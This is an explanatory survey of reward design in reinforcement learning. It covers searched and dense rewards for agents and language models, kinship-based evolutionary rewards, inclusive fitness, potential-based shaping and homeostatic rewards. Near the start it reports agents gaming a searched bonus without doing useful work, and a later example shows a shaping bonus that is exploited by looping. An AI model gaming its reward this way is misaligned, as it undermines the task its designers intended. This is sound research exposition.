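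Recent agents can still gain a lot from an added reward on tasks where they seldom succeed. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards to add to the task reward of PPO agents in small grid puzzles. The candidates rewarded seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, and operating a door or box. Adding the best one also worked better than the task reward alone on a puzzle that the search had not used, although only 4 of 20 agents solved it. Metoyer had discarded puzzles that the agents learned easily, so the experiment provides little evidence about strong agents.

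The agent could also exploit the searched reward. When Metoyer added an action that let the agent collect this extra reward without doing anything useful, average success during training on one puzzle fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents given only the task reward. The search had never included such an action, and the best reward for one set of worlds can be worse than the true objective in another.

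Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can vary how often a model succeeds before training. The designer's objective is usually a correct final answer, and an *outcome reward* is 1 for that and 0 for anything else. A *dense reward* also gives credit for partial progress. The parallel with fitness is imperfect, because many dense rewards give earlier feedback on the same objective rather than replacing it with another.

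In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned from the outcome reward after a plateau of 40 training steps, but a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never learned. Some models that failed with the outcome reward learned when the reward instead measured how many edits separated their output from the quotation.

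In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove that, for a simplified language model, outcome rewards work efficiently when the model already has a reasonable chance of producing the right answer. Otherwise, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. They also prove that checking each step can avoid this exponential growth. For example, guessing six symbols with ten options each takes about a million attempts if only the full answer is checked, but about 60 guesses are enough if each symbol is checked in turn.

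Results on harder tasks are mixed. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model playing a text game with PPO succeeded 41% of the time with sparse rewards, 29% with denser ones and 58% with the densest. With RLOO, another learning method, it succeeded 55% of the time with both dense versions and 35% with sparse rewards. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports better results for sparse rewards (68%) than for dense ones (54%), but attributes 70% of the gap to different learning rates. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on outcomes alone made models worse at abductive reasoning (inferring explanations). Giving correct intermediate steps a fifth of the reward weight reversed this decline.

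Some researchers change the objective and reward a model if any of k attempts is correct. A model that is right 10% of the time then succeeds on 34% of groups of four, and the objective favors more varied attempts. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that this improves exploration, and that further training can turn the improvement into higher single-answer accuracy. But *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) cites two studies in which single-answer accuracy fell under this kind of training.

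A dense reward can do better than an outcome reward after the same number of updates, but worse with the same amount of computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that introduced r_F, reports 1,668 training runs on six small models. Its main dense reward estimates the chance of success at several points in a solution by sampling ways to finish it, and gives credit for each increase. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, this dense reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of the outcome reward after the same number of updates. But the extra sampling used 91% of the generated text. With the same amount of text, the outcome reward allowed 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. At equal training time, it was still 7.8 points ahead.

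## How can a reward count offspring and relatives?

A reward function can record a meal as soon as the agent eats it. But much of an animal's biological fitness comes from the survival of its genes in others, such as its children, the nieces it helped to feed and descendants born after its death. A reward that counts all of this has to measure how much each living agent matters to the learner's fitness, and has to reward the learner for events that occur after its death.

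### Counting gene copies

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes and colleagues distinguish an agent from a *replicator*, the thing that evolution copies. In biology the replicator is the gene, and each animal carries many. The animal learns, but selection favours whatever makes genes multiply. The evolutionary reward therefore counts copies of the agent's genes, whichever bodies carry them.

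Each agent carries a list of genes, written as whole numbers. The *kinship* k(i, j) between agents i and j is the share of positions at which their genes match. An agent with the genes [3, 1, 4, 2] and one with [3, 1, 5, 7] match at two of four positions, so their kinship is 0.5. An agent's kinship with itself or with a clone is 1.

At each step of its life, the agent receives its summed kinship with every living agent, including itself:

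K = sum over all living agents j of k(i, j)

At its last step it receives a final reward for the gene copies that outlive it. If T is the first step after its death, this is

final reward = K_T + γK_(T+1) + γ²K_(T+2) + …

An agent with one clone and two relatives that each share half its genes earns 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 per step. After it dies, the clone and relatives still add up to 2 per step. If they lived indefinitely and never bred, the final reward at γ = 0.9 would be 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

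The final reward continues the discounted series of step rewards, so the agent's return is the discounted sum of K over the whole future, and death removes only the agent's own contribution. If the agent in the example could live forever, its return would be 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Its own life contributes 10 of this, as does its clone's. Dying to save the clone would leave the return unchanged, and dying to save the clone and one of the other relatives would raise it by 5. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is said to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight first cousins, who on average share a half and an eighth of a person's genes by descent. Without the final reward, the agent would lose all 30 by dying and would have no reason to care what happened to its family afterwards.

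No agent could calculate this reward from its own experience, because the reward depends on the genes of everyone alive, including those alive after the agent's death. Abrantes and colleagues accept that the reward has to come from outside the agent and is possible only in a simulation.

### Estimating a reward for life after death

A simulation could calculate an agent's final reward by continuing after its death and adding up its kinship with the surviving agents at each step. Discounting makes later steps count for less, so in a world that can feed 100 agents, with γ = 0.9, the first 88 steps after a death are enough to get within 0.1 of the exact reward. *Evolutionary Value-Decomposition Networks* (E-VDN), the learning algorithm that Abrantes and colleagues propose, instead estimates the reward when the agent dies.

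E-VDN extends an earlier method for teams whose members all receive the same reward. That method gives each member its own value estimate, based on what that member observes, and treats the team's value as the sum of these estimates. Teams are all or nothing, but families come in degrees and overlap. A person's cousins on the mother's side and on the father's side all belong to that person's family, yet the two sets of cousins may be unrelated to each other. E-VDN therefore gives each agent i its own family value, an average of its relatives' estimates weighted by kinship:

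Qⁱ = [sum over living j of k(i, j) · qʲ] / [sum over living j of k(i, j)]

where qʲ is agent j's own estimate. An average suits families better than a sum because births and deaths keep changing the number of members. Learning then works as follows:

1. Each agent chooses the action with the highest estimate in its own network, apart from occasional random exploration.
2. If the agent survives the step, the target for its family value is the reward K plus γ times the best family value at the next step, as in ordinary Q-learning.
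3. If the agent dies, the target is the family value that its survivors give, weighted by their kinship with the dead agent. If it has no surviving kin, the target is 0.
4. The algorithm adjusts the networks of all the relatives in the average so that the family value moves towards the target.

The earlier example shows why step 3 can work. The dead agent and its clone have the same genes, so they have the same kinship with everyone else. The clone will keep earning 2 per step, and if learning has gone well, its family value is already close to 20. The algorithm uses this value as the dead agent's final reward. The estimate should be rougher when only partial relatives survive, because their prospects reflect a partly different set of genes.

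E-VDN learns from fresh steps collected in 400 parallel copies of the world, rather than from a store of past experience as DQN usually does. The other agents are learning too, so old experience soon stops matching how they behave.

### Four eras in a world of clones

The first test, the *asexual environment*, is a grid of 50 by 50 squares with five founders, each with a different single-gene genome. Children are exact genetic copies of their parents, so any two agents have a kinship of either 1 or 0. An agent eats one unit of food per step, can breed between the ages of 5 and 40, and dies by about age 50. The parent gives each newborn 10 units of food. Agents can attack their neighbours. Two attacks kill a healthy agent, and the killer takes half of the food the victim carried. Each agent sees the 25 squares around it and its kinship with any agents there.

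Abrantes and colleagues divide the training history into four eras. In the first, agents learned to survive and to attack everyone they met, which made sense while the founders were unrelated to one another. In the second, they gathered enough food to breed. Births rose quickly, but agents now met relatives more often and kept attacking, so violence within families peaked and lifespans fell. In the third, they learned to recognise and spare kin, and the average lifespan peaked. In the fourth, old infertile agents let younger relatives eat them. The population grew, but the average lifespan fell again.

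The reward calculation explains the last era. At γ = 0.9, an infertile agent with ten steps to live adds at most 6.5 to its family's discounted total. A newborn clone that lives for 50 steps adds 9.9, even before it has children. So if the food from an old agent's body leads to one extra birth within about four steps, its death increases the family's total, although an agent rewarded only for its own survival would never choose to die for this.

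To test whether cannibalism helped, the researchers blocked all attacks within one family and compared its average size over 90 test runs with its size when attacks were allowed. In the fourth era, the family was much smaller without cannibalism. Earlier eras showed the opposite result, which suggests that the agents had to learn which relatives to eat before cannibalism could help.

They also compared E-VDN with CMA-ES, a method that does not learn from individual steps. CMA-ES samples many sets of network weights from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each set by how well agents do with it, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. The score was at first the number of family members summed over time, and later the size of the family after 500 steps. When each method had 20 processors, E-VDN produced larger populations, longer lives and more births than CMA-ES. The CMA-ES families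 had learned to sweep the world in a diagonal line, which harvests food efficiently when no rival is present. When the two best families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out.

This is good evidence that E-VDN outperformed CMA-ES in this world, but weaker evidence about the reward's effect. The comparison changed the whole learning method, and CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where opponents also learn. Testing the reward itself would mean training the same learner with several rewards and comparing the resulting families.

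In the second test, the *sexual environment*, each agent has 32 genes and needs a fertile neighbour to breed. The child takes a random half of its genes from each parent, so kinship can take any of 33 values from 0 to 1. Finding a mate is dangerous at first because the founders are unrelated and neighbours often attack. But an agent that keeps its distance may lose sight of every possible mate. The agents all shared one policy. With training, the founders' genes survived better, and fertile agents seemed to gather in one region of the map to breed.

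The comparison with CMA-ES used the standard evolutionary reward defined above. The main plot of the four eras and the results for sexual reproduction used a denser reward, which weights the food that each relative collects by kinship. The four eras also appeared with the standard reward, but less smoothly. One family would pull ahead, and when the others caught up, the population went through upheavals that the researchers named the First and Second Family Wars.

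Abrantes and colleagues call a reward *aligned* if maximising it also maximises fitness, meaning the survival and reproduction of the agent's genes. They argue that the evolutionary reward is always aligned, but do not guarantee that it is optimal. An aligned reward may not be optimal because it can be slow to learn from. For example, a family that gathers food badly takes a while to starve, so the evolutionary reward drops well after the mistake. Abrantes and colleagues used a denser reward to speed up training.

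### Payoffs weighted by genetic similarity

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, doubt that those experiments clearly demonstrate social behaviour beyond the logic of teams. They study partial kinship in a much simpler setting, where each encounter gives each agent a payoff at once. An agent's *inclusive reward* is its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by genetic similarity:

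inclusive reward of i = payoff of i + sum over other agents j of h(i, j) × payoff of j

The similarity h is again the share of matching genes, so it is the same quantity as kinship in the evolutionary reward.

Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, where b is greater than c. A player who cares only about its own payoff always defects, since that saves c whatever the partner does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Now suppose that b = 2 and c = 1, and that the players have the genes [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 0], which gives h = 0.75:

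| Player | Partner | Player's payoff | Partner's payoff | Player's inclusive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 2 | −1 | 1.25 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The player now does better by cooperating whatever the partner does. In general, switching from defection to cooperation changes the player's own payoff by −c and the partner's by +b, so it changes the inclusive reward by hb − c. Cooperation is the better choice whenever

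hb > c

Replacing h with genetic relatedness r gives *Hamilton's rule*, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in the 1960s to explain how organisms can evolve to help others even when helping reduces their own reproduction. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* describes the same change in biology, where relatedness can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a *harmony game*, in which mutual cooperation is the stable outcome.

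In the first experiment, Rosseau and colleagues gave agents six genes with two variants each and created one agent for each of the 64 possible genotypes. Every agent played every other agent, and itself, at each step. An agent could recognise its opponent but knew neither the opponent's genes nor its past moves. It learned a separate policy for each opponent by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0. At each of three cost-to-benefit ratios (c/b), the agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them was above c/b and to defect against the rest. When the reward was each agent's own payoff, all agents defected.

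Hamilton's rule follows from the reward by the one line of algebra above, so the match is not very surprising. The experiment shows that Q-learners can find the behaviour the reward favours without seeing any genes, but not that natural selection would favour that behaviour. A difference between h and r suggests that it often would not. According to *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, an individual has a relatedness of 1 to itself and 0 to a random member of the population. The average similarity among these 64 agents is 0.5, so a linear scale with those two fixed points would set r = 2h − 1.

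If c/b is 0.4, an agent with the inclusive reward cooperates with everyone who matches it on at least three of six genes, which is 42 of the 64 genotypes. If the reward used relatedness instead of raw similarity, the agent would require at least five matches, and only 7 genotypes would qualify. Relatedness counts only similarity above the population average, because helping an average member benefits carriers and non-carriers of a gene alike and so does not raise the gene's share of the population. The evolutionary reward also uses raw matches. In the asexual world, one founder's gene eventually takes over, and from then on every agent counts every other as a full relative.

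The second experiment tests *limited dispersal*, the tendency of organisms to stay near their birthplace and so meet relatives more often than they would by chance. The agents could no longer tell opponents apart, so they had to learn one behaviour for all of them. The network held eight groups of eight clones, and each agent had nine neighbours on average. The researchers varied the *dispersal coefficient*, the chance of a link between two agents from different groups divided by the chance of a link within a group.

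With a coefficient of 0.1, about five of the nine neighbours are clones. The average similarity to a neighbour is then about 0.75, so cooperating with everyone is worthwhile once the benefit exceeds 1.34 times the cost. With a coefficient of 1, only one neighbour in nine is a clone, the average similarity is about 0.49 and the benefit has to exceed twice the cost. As expected from these thresholds, agents cooperated more when dispersal was low and when the benefit was large compared with the cost. They also cooperated more with the inclusive reward than with individual payoffs, although some cooperation appeared with individual payoffs too.

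Agents can also evolve to help their kin without any reward for it. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), simulated agents that could tell adults, infants and their own offspring apart evolved to feed relatives. Their world had no explicit fitness measure, and only a simple physiology determined which agents survived and bred. A kinship reward lets agents learn such behaviour within their lifetimes, but the designer has to decide in advance how much each relative counts.

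Some engineers use Hamilton's rule without defining relatedness by genes. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) measures a machine's fitness by its productivity and defines relatedness by how its tasks relate to those of other machines. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the rule to safety, so that an agent may accept more risk to protect a more important neighbour.

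### Longevity, replication or both

In a game with fixed payoffs, the designer has already decided what fitness is. For worlds in which agents move about, breed and die, Rosseau and colleagues propose three rewards but do not test them:

- The *longevity reward* adds up similarity over the different genotypes alive, and counts each genotype once however many agents carry it.
- The *replication reward* is the change in summed similarity since the previous step, so births add to it and deaths subtract from it.
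- The *combined reward* is the summed similarity with every living agent. It has the same form as the step reward of Abrantes and colleagues.

The agent in the first example would earn 3 per step from the combined reward. It would earn only 2 from the longevity reward if its two half-related relatives had different genotypes, because its clone would add nothing. Its replication reward would be 0 as long as nobody was born or died.

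Rosseau and colleagues expect partial similarity to lead to politics that teams cannot produce. Suppose type A shares 60% of its genes with type B and 60% with type C, but B and C share only 20% with each other. When food is short, B and C may fight, while A has reason to help both. A might mediate between them. It might also join one side and wipe out the other, since having one related type left is better for A than having B and C destroy each other.

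The choice between the combined and replication rewards looks important at first. Let a family's summed kinship over five steps be 1, 2, 3, 3, 1:

| Step | Summed kinship K | Combined reward | Change since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | | 10 | 0 |

A second family with counts of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 would have a combined total of 6 and a total change of +1. The combined reward, which measures how many gene copies lived and for how long, ranks the first family higher. The replication reward ranks the second higher because it measures how many more copies there are at the end than at the start.

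With discounting over an infinite horizon, this disagreement disappears. Let K₀ be the summed kinship at the start, before the agent has acted. The two returns are

C = K₁ + γK₂ + γ²K₃ + …

R = (K₁ − K₀) + γ(K₂ − K₁) + γ²(K₃ − K₂) + …

In R, the term K₁ appears once with weight 1 and once with weight −γ, K₂ appears with weights γ and −γ², and so on. Collecting these terms gives

R = (1 − γ)C − K₀

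No policy can change K₀, and 1 − γ is positive. Any policy with a higher expected C therefore has a higher expected R, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For the sums in the proof to be finite, K must stay below some limit, as it does in any world with limited food.

If both families die out right after the fifth step, then measured from the first step at γ = 0.9, the first family has C = 7.86 and R = −0.21, and the second has C = 4.17 and R = −0.58. The first family now scores higher under both rewards.

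The earlier disagreement came from stopping the count. If both sums end after T steps, the relation becomes

R = (1 − γ)C + γᵀK_T − K₀

The extra term rewards having many relatives alive at the cut-off. Without discounting (γ = 1), the term with C vanishes and only K_T − K₀ is left. The equivalence also fails if an agent's rewards end at its death, so both reward functions need a final amount that covers the steps after death.

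The same result follows from a general rule about rewards. If K′ is the summed kinship after a step, then

K′ − K = (1 − γ)K′ + (γK′ − K)

The first part is the combined reward times a positive constant. The second has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains that neither scaling the reward by a positive constant nor adding such a term changes the ranking of policies. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the only other change that always preserves the ranking is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

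The longevity reward can rank policies differently from the combined reward. Suppose one policy produces ten clones that live for ten steps and then die out, while another produces a line that always has exactly one living member. At γ = 0.9, the combined reward is about 65 for the clones and 10 for the line, while the longevity reward is about 6.5 for the clones and 10 for the line.

Agents may learn at different speeds from rewards that rank policies identically. A family that stays at 20 clones receives 20 per step from the combined reward and nothing from the replication reward. The replication reward directly signals births and deaths, whereas with the combined reward the agent must notice a small change in a large number. Rosseau and colleagues plan to try all three rewards in Neural MMO, starting from a single agent whose genes can mutate as it reproduces.

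### Are relatives counted twice?

Biologists have long objected to adding up the success of relatives in this way. In 1964, Hamilton defined *inclusive fitness* as the number of an individual's own offspring, excluding the effects of its social environment (such as help from siblings), plus the extra offspring it causes its relatives to have, weighted by relatedness. *The inclusive fitness controversy* stresses that this makes inclusive fitness a causal property of one organism. Relatives' offspring count only if the organism's behaviour caused them to be born.

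The biologist Alan Grafen showed in 1982 what goes wrong otherwise. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, retell the example. A gene causes its carrier to have c fewer offspring and the carrier's full siblings to have b more in total. Half of a carrier's siblings carry the gene too, on average, so the carrier also receives help worth ½b. A careless count adds this to its own offspring and then adds ½b again for the help it gives:

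(½b − c) + ½b = b − c

The correct total is ½b − c, which leaves out the help received. If b = 3 and c = 2, this total is −0.5, so the gene will decline. Including the help received would give +1 and wrongly imply that the gene will spread.

It is easy to double-count relatives in a verbal argument. Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, discuss whether chicks should beg less honestly if their parents are likely to separate. One argument was that they should not, because a chick would gain two sets of half-siblings in place of one set of full siblings, and 2 × ¼ = ½. But most of those half-siblings would exist whatever the chick did, so the chick should count only the benefit they get from the food it leaves them. If a chick's restraint is worth B to each parent's next brood, the chick gains 2B × ½ = B when the parents stay together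 and 2B × ¼ = ½B when they separate. Chicks should therefore beg less honestly when separation is likely, which fits data from 60 species of birds.

Both the evolutionary reward and the inclusive reward add up relatives' whole success, not just the part the agent caused. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, criticise exactly this formula. Write V(i, j) for the payoff of an individual that plays strategy i against a partner that plays j. They call the first expression below a simple weighted sum and argue that the second is inclusive fitness, in a population where j is the usual strategy:

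simple weighted sum = V(i, j) + r · V(j, i)

inclusive fitness = V(i, j) + r · [V(j, i) − V(j, j)]

The weighted sum is clearly a faulty measure of what an agent has achieved. An idle agent with 20 living siblings would earn 11 per step, while an agent that had raised two children and had two living siblings would earn 3.

However, this fault does not change which action is best. The two expressions differ only by r · V(j, j), which does not depend on the agent's own strategy i. In the earlier game with a cooperating partner, subtracting this term lowers the reward for cooperating from 1.75 to 1.00 and the reward for defecting from 1.25 to 0.50, so cooperating is still better by 0.5. Relatives that would live and breed whatever the agent did add the same amount to the return of every policy, so they cannot affect which policy is best. They can slow learning, because chance variation in their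 survival and breeding adds noise to the agent's reward.

Biologists disagree about the same comparison. Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, argue that an organism should maximise all its own offspring, including those it owes to help, plus its weighted effects on relatives. To avoid double counting, they compare this total with what it would have been if that organism alone had behaved differently. Wild and West reply that Hamilton's definition never contained the error that this correction cancels. They add that an organism cannot maximise the help it receives, because it does not control what others do. For a learner with a fixed set of neighbours, both sides calculate the same change in fitness from a change in its own behaviour when the effects of actions add up.

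The reply depends on holding the relatives' behaviour fixed. The independent Q-learners of Rosseau and colleagues come close to this, because each has its own table and treats the others as part of its environment. Accordingly, they stopped cooperating at hb = c, not at b = c. But if a designer gives two siblings the same policy and scores it by their inclusive rewards, the siblings' behaviour changes together. Let h = 0.5, b = 1.5 and c = 1. A sibling that cooperates alone changes its inclusive reward by 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so it should defect. If both cooperate, each has a payoff of 0.5 and an inclusive reward of 0.75, against 0 if both defect. A search over shared policies would therefore choose cooperation here, and for any other b greater than c.

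This is Grafen's error again, since the score counts both the help each sibling gives and the help it receives. The underlying pattern is that relatives with the same gene tend to behave alike, which Fromhage and Jennions call the *mirror effect*. The CMA-ES comparison did not have this problem because relatives in the asexual world are clones, and for clones hb > c and b > c are the same condition. Where relatives share only some of their genes, a designer can avoid the problem by changing one agent's policy at a time while keeping its relatives' policies fixed.

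## How do fitness-based rewards compare with hand-designed ones?

Most reinforcement learning agents learn from a hand-designed reward, for which a person has chosen terms and weights that guide the agent towards a task. A designer who uses a fitness-based reward has fewer choices to make, because the fitness function already fixes what the rewards must add up to. The two kinds differ on seven points:

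| | Fitness-based reward | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the goal | Exact, but only to the fitness function | Exact for potential-based shaping of a correct reward; otherwise depends on the terms and weights |
| Frequency of the signal | Frequent for meals, rare for births | As frequent as the designer likes |
| Tracing reward to its cause | Easy if fitness changes soon after the action, hard if it changes much later | Usually easier, because the designer can reward intermediate steps |
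| Design labour | Choosing a fitness function and a way to measure it | Choosing terms and weights, then retuning them |
| Openness to exploitation | Through errors in the fitness function | Through errors in the goal and in every added term |
| Transfer to new environments | Good if the fitness function still fits and the agent can still learn from it | Poor for terms that assume a particular layout or learner |
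| Measurable while the agent runs | Meals yes, grandchildren rarely, gene copies only in a simulation | Usually, because designers pick things they can measure |

The right-hand column covers everything from additions that provably leave the goal unchanged to rewards for a different goal altogether.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress to a reward that comes too rarely, a practice called *shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that does not change which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising it is, and adds this to the reward for a step from s to s′:

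added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give a small example. An agent moves along a row of four places with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip and does best by never reaching the goal. Suppose the designer instead assigns the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A move forward still gives 2, but a move back gives −4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

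The general proof starts from the equation that the best possible values satisfy:

Q\*(s, a) = 𝔼[r + γ · max Q\*(s′, b)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = 𝔼[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q\*(s′, b) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. The values of any policy shift in the same way, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original one. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

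A shaped reward can be fitness-based. If γ is 1 and the potential is 0 at the start and end of life, the shaping terms cancel and the total reward is still F(h). Suppose the potential for the two-box forager is 0.2 whenever a box is half-open and 0 otherwise. The forager gains 0.2 when it opens a box and loses 0.2 on the next step, whether or not it eats. In the Boxes experiment, by contrast, the best reward function let the agent keep its bonus.

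Müller and Kudenko (2026) note in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that when episodes are finite, the guarantee requires every final state to have a potential of 0. Otherwise, a leftover term rewards the agent for ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

The guarantee doesn't cover how much a given potential helps. The ideal potential is the true long-run value of each state. The best action then has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues instead used an estimate in one of their tests, where the agent had to cross a grid and moves worked 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps left as roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and set the potential to the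 negative of that number. They report that potentials of this kind can greatly shorten learning.

Müller and Kudenko say that writing a potential usually takes expert knowledge and a lot of engineering. They instead learn the potential from a small AI model's comparisons of pairs of images. The model sometimes picks the wrong image, which can slow learning, but potential-based shaping guarantees that these mistakes don't change the goal.

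### A head start that wears off

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proved that a Q-learner gains nothing from potential-based shaping that it could not get from better starting values. Take one learner that receives the shaping reward, and a second that does not but has Φ(s) added to every entry of its table at the start. After each step, Q-learning changes an entry in proportion to an error. The errors of the two learners are

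first: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

second: r + γ · max [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so the same experience changes both tables by the same amount. The second learner's entries stay higher by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Learners that choose actions by comparing entries, as the forager does, therefore behave identically.

Singh and colleagues base their criticism of shaping on this result. Learning gradually overwrites starting values. With a step size of 0.1, for example, an entry's starting value has a direct weight of only about 0.5% after 50 updates. They argue that in the version of the Boxes experiment with no food for the first 10,000 steps, a shaping reward for handling boxes would help only if its effect lasted until food appeared. They contrast this with curiosity in animals, which does not fade with learning.

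They also object that preserving the optimal policy is of limited use to an agent that cannot reach it. The agent with the hidden worms is an extreme case, because it computes the best plan under its faulty model at every step. A potential based on its observations would lower the value of all its actions in a state equally, so the agent would go back into the same empty corridor, whereas the exploration bonus that got it out changed which plan was best.

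Wiewiora's result has limits. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for exact equivalence unrealistically strict and cites a proof that some kinds of shaping speed up learners that build a model of their environment. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful when states are continuous and the learner can't use a table of values.

Even a perfect potential can be slow to help, because its benefit depends on the learner's starting values, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If those values are 0 and the best action is also worth 0, every untried action looks as good as the best one, and the agent has to try them all. Starting slightly below 0 avoids this. A bad potential can greatly slow learning, because a Q-learner whose starting values are too low may need exponentially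 long to reach the goal for the first time.

### Rewards for keeping the body in balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build a reward from the body's need to keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar near set points. They write the state of the body as a list of N variables, H = (h₁, …, h_N), with set points h₁\*, …, h_N\*. The *drive* is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points:

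D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N\* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

If m and n are both 2, the drive is straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin prefer n > m > 1 because it makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With n = 4, m = 2 and only one variable, the drive is the square of the deviation. A snack that reduces a food deficit from 5 to 4 then gives a reward of 25 − 16 = 9, while one that reduces it from 2 to 1 gives 3. If the animal also has a water deficit of 5, the reward for the first snack falls to about 5.7. In the foraging world, by contrast, the fitness-based reward for a meal is always the same.

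Without discounting, the rewards add up to

D(H₀) − D(H_T)

so only the first and last states of the body count. Suppose one animal with a deficit of 10 eats at once and stays at its set point, while another lets its deficit grow to 20 and then 30 before it recovers through 20 to 0. Both have a total reward of 10, even though the second nearly starved.

Discounting separates them. At γ = 0.9 the first animal's return is still 10, but the second's is 3.68. In general, the discounted return over an infinite future is

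D(H₀) − (1 − γ) · [D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …]

The starting drive is fixed, so an agent that maximises this return also minimises its discounted deviations from the set points. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal with this reward must discount the future to keep its body stable, whereas an agent with a fitness-based reward must not discount it.

Drive-reduction rewards give frequent feedback, and the body can measure many of the variables involved. They also account for behaviour that prevents a deficit. Rats that repeatedly received alcohol after a cue learned to counteract the fall in body temperature that alcohol causes, and simulated agents with this reward learned the same response. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends this approach to eating over longer periods.

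As a measure of fitness, though, the reward leaves out reproduction. An animal that stays perfectly balanced gets as much reward as possible even if it never breeds, and it loses reward if it uses up its reserves to feed its young. The reward can also be inaccurate. Food takes time to affect the body, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the effect from taste and texture. They connect errors in this estimate with overeating of very palatable food.

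### Food collected by kin

The denser reward that Abrantes and colleagues used to speed up training is a designed substitute for their count of gene copies. They called it the *sugary* reward:

reward of i = sum over living agents j of k(i, j) × food that j collects

As before, k is kinship. If an agent finds no food on a step while its clone (k = 1) collects 2 units and two relatives (k = 0.5) collect 1 and 3, the agent's reward is 0 + 2 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4.

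*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* explains that a reward based on gene counts responds late to bad foraging. A newborn that finds no food takes about ten steps to starve. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a change ten steps away has 35% of its full weight, and the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions caused it. The hand-designed sugary reward is lower on the same step that the family fails to collect food.

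Abrantes and colleagues consider the two rewards almost equivalent in their simple worlds, because large families collect more food and well-fed families grow. They still call the gene count more correct, since it measures exactly what they want to maximise. The two rewards can disagree when extra food does not lead to births. In a family of ten clones that each collect 1 unit of food per step, each member gets a sugary reward of 10. If a family has only five clones, all too old to breed, but each collects 3 units, the sugary reward rises to 15 even though the gene count falls from 10 to 5.

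The sugary reward is also only partly easier to measure. An observer could see how much food an agent collects, but computing the reward still requires knowing every agent's genes.

### Agents that went in circles

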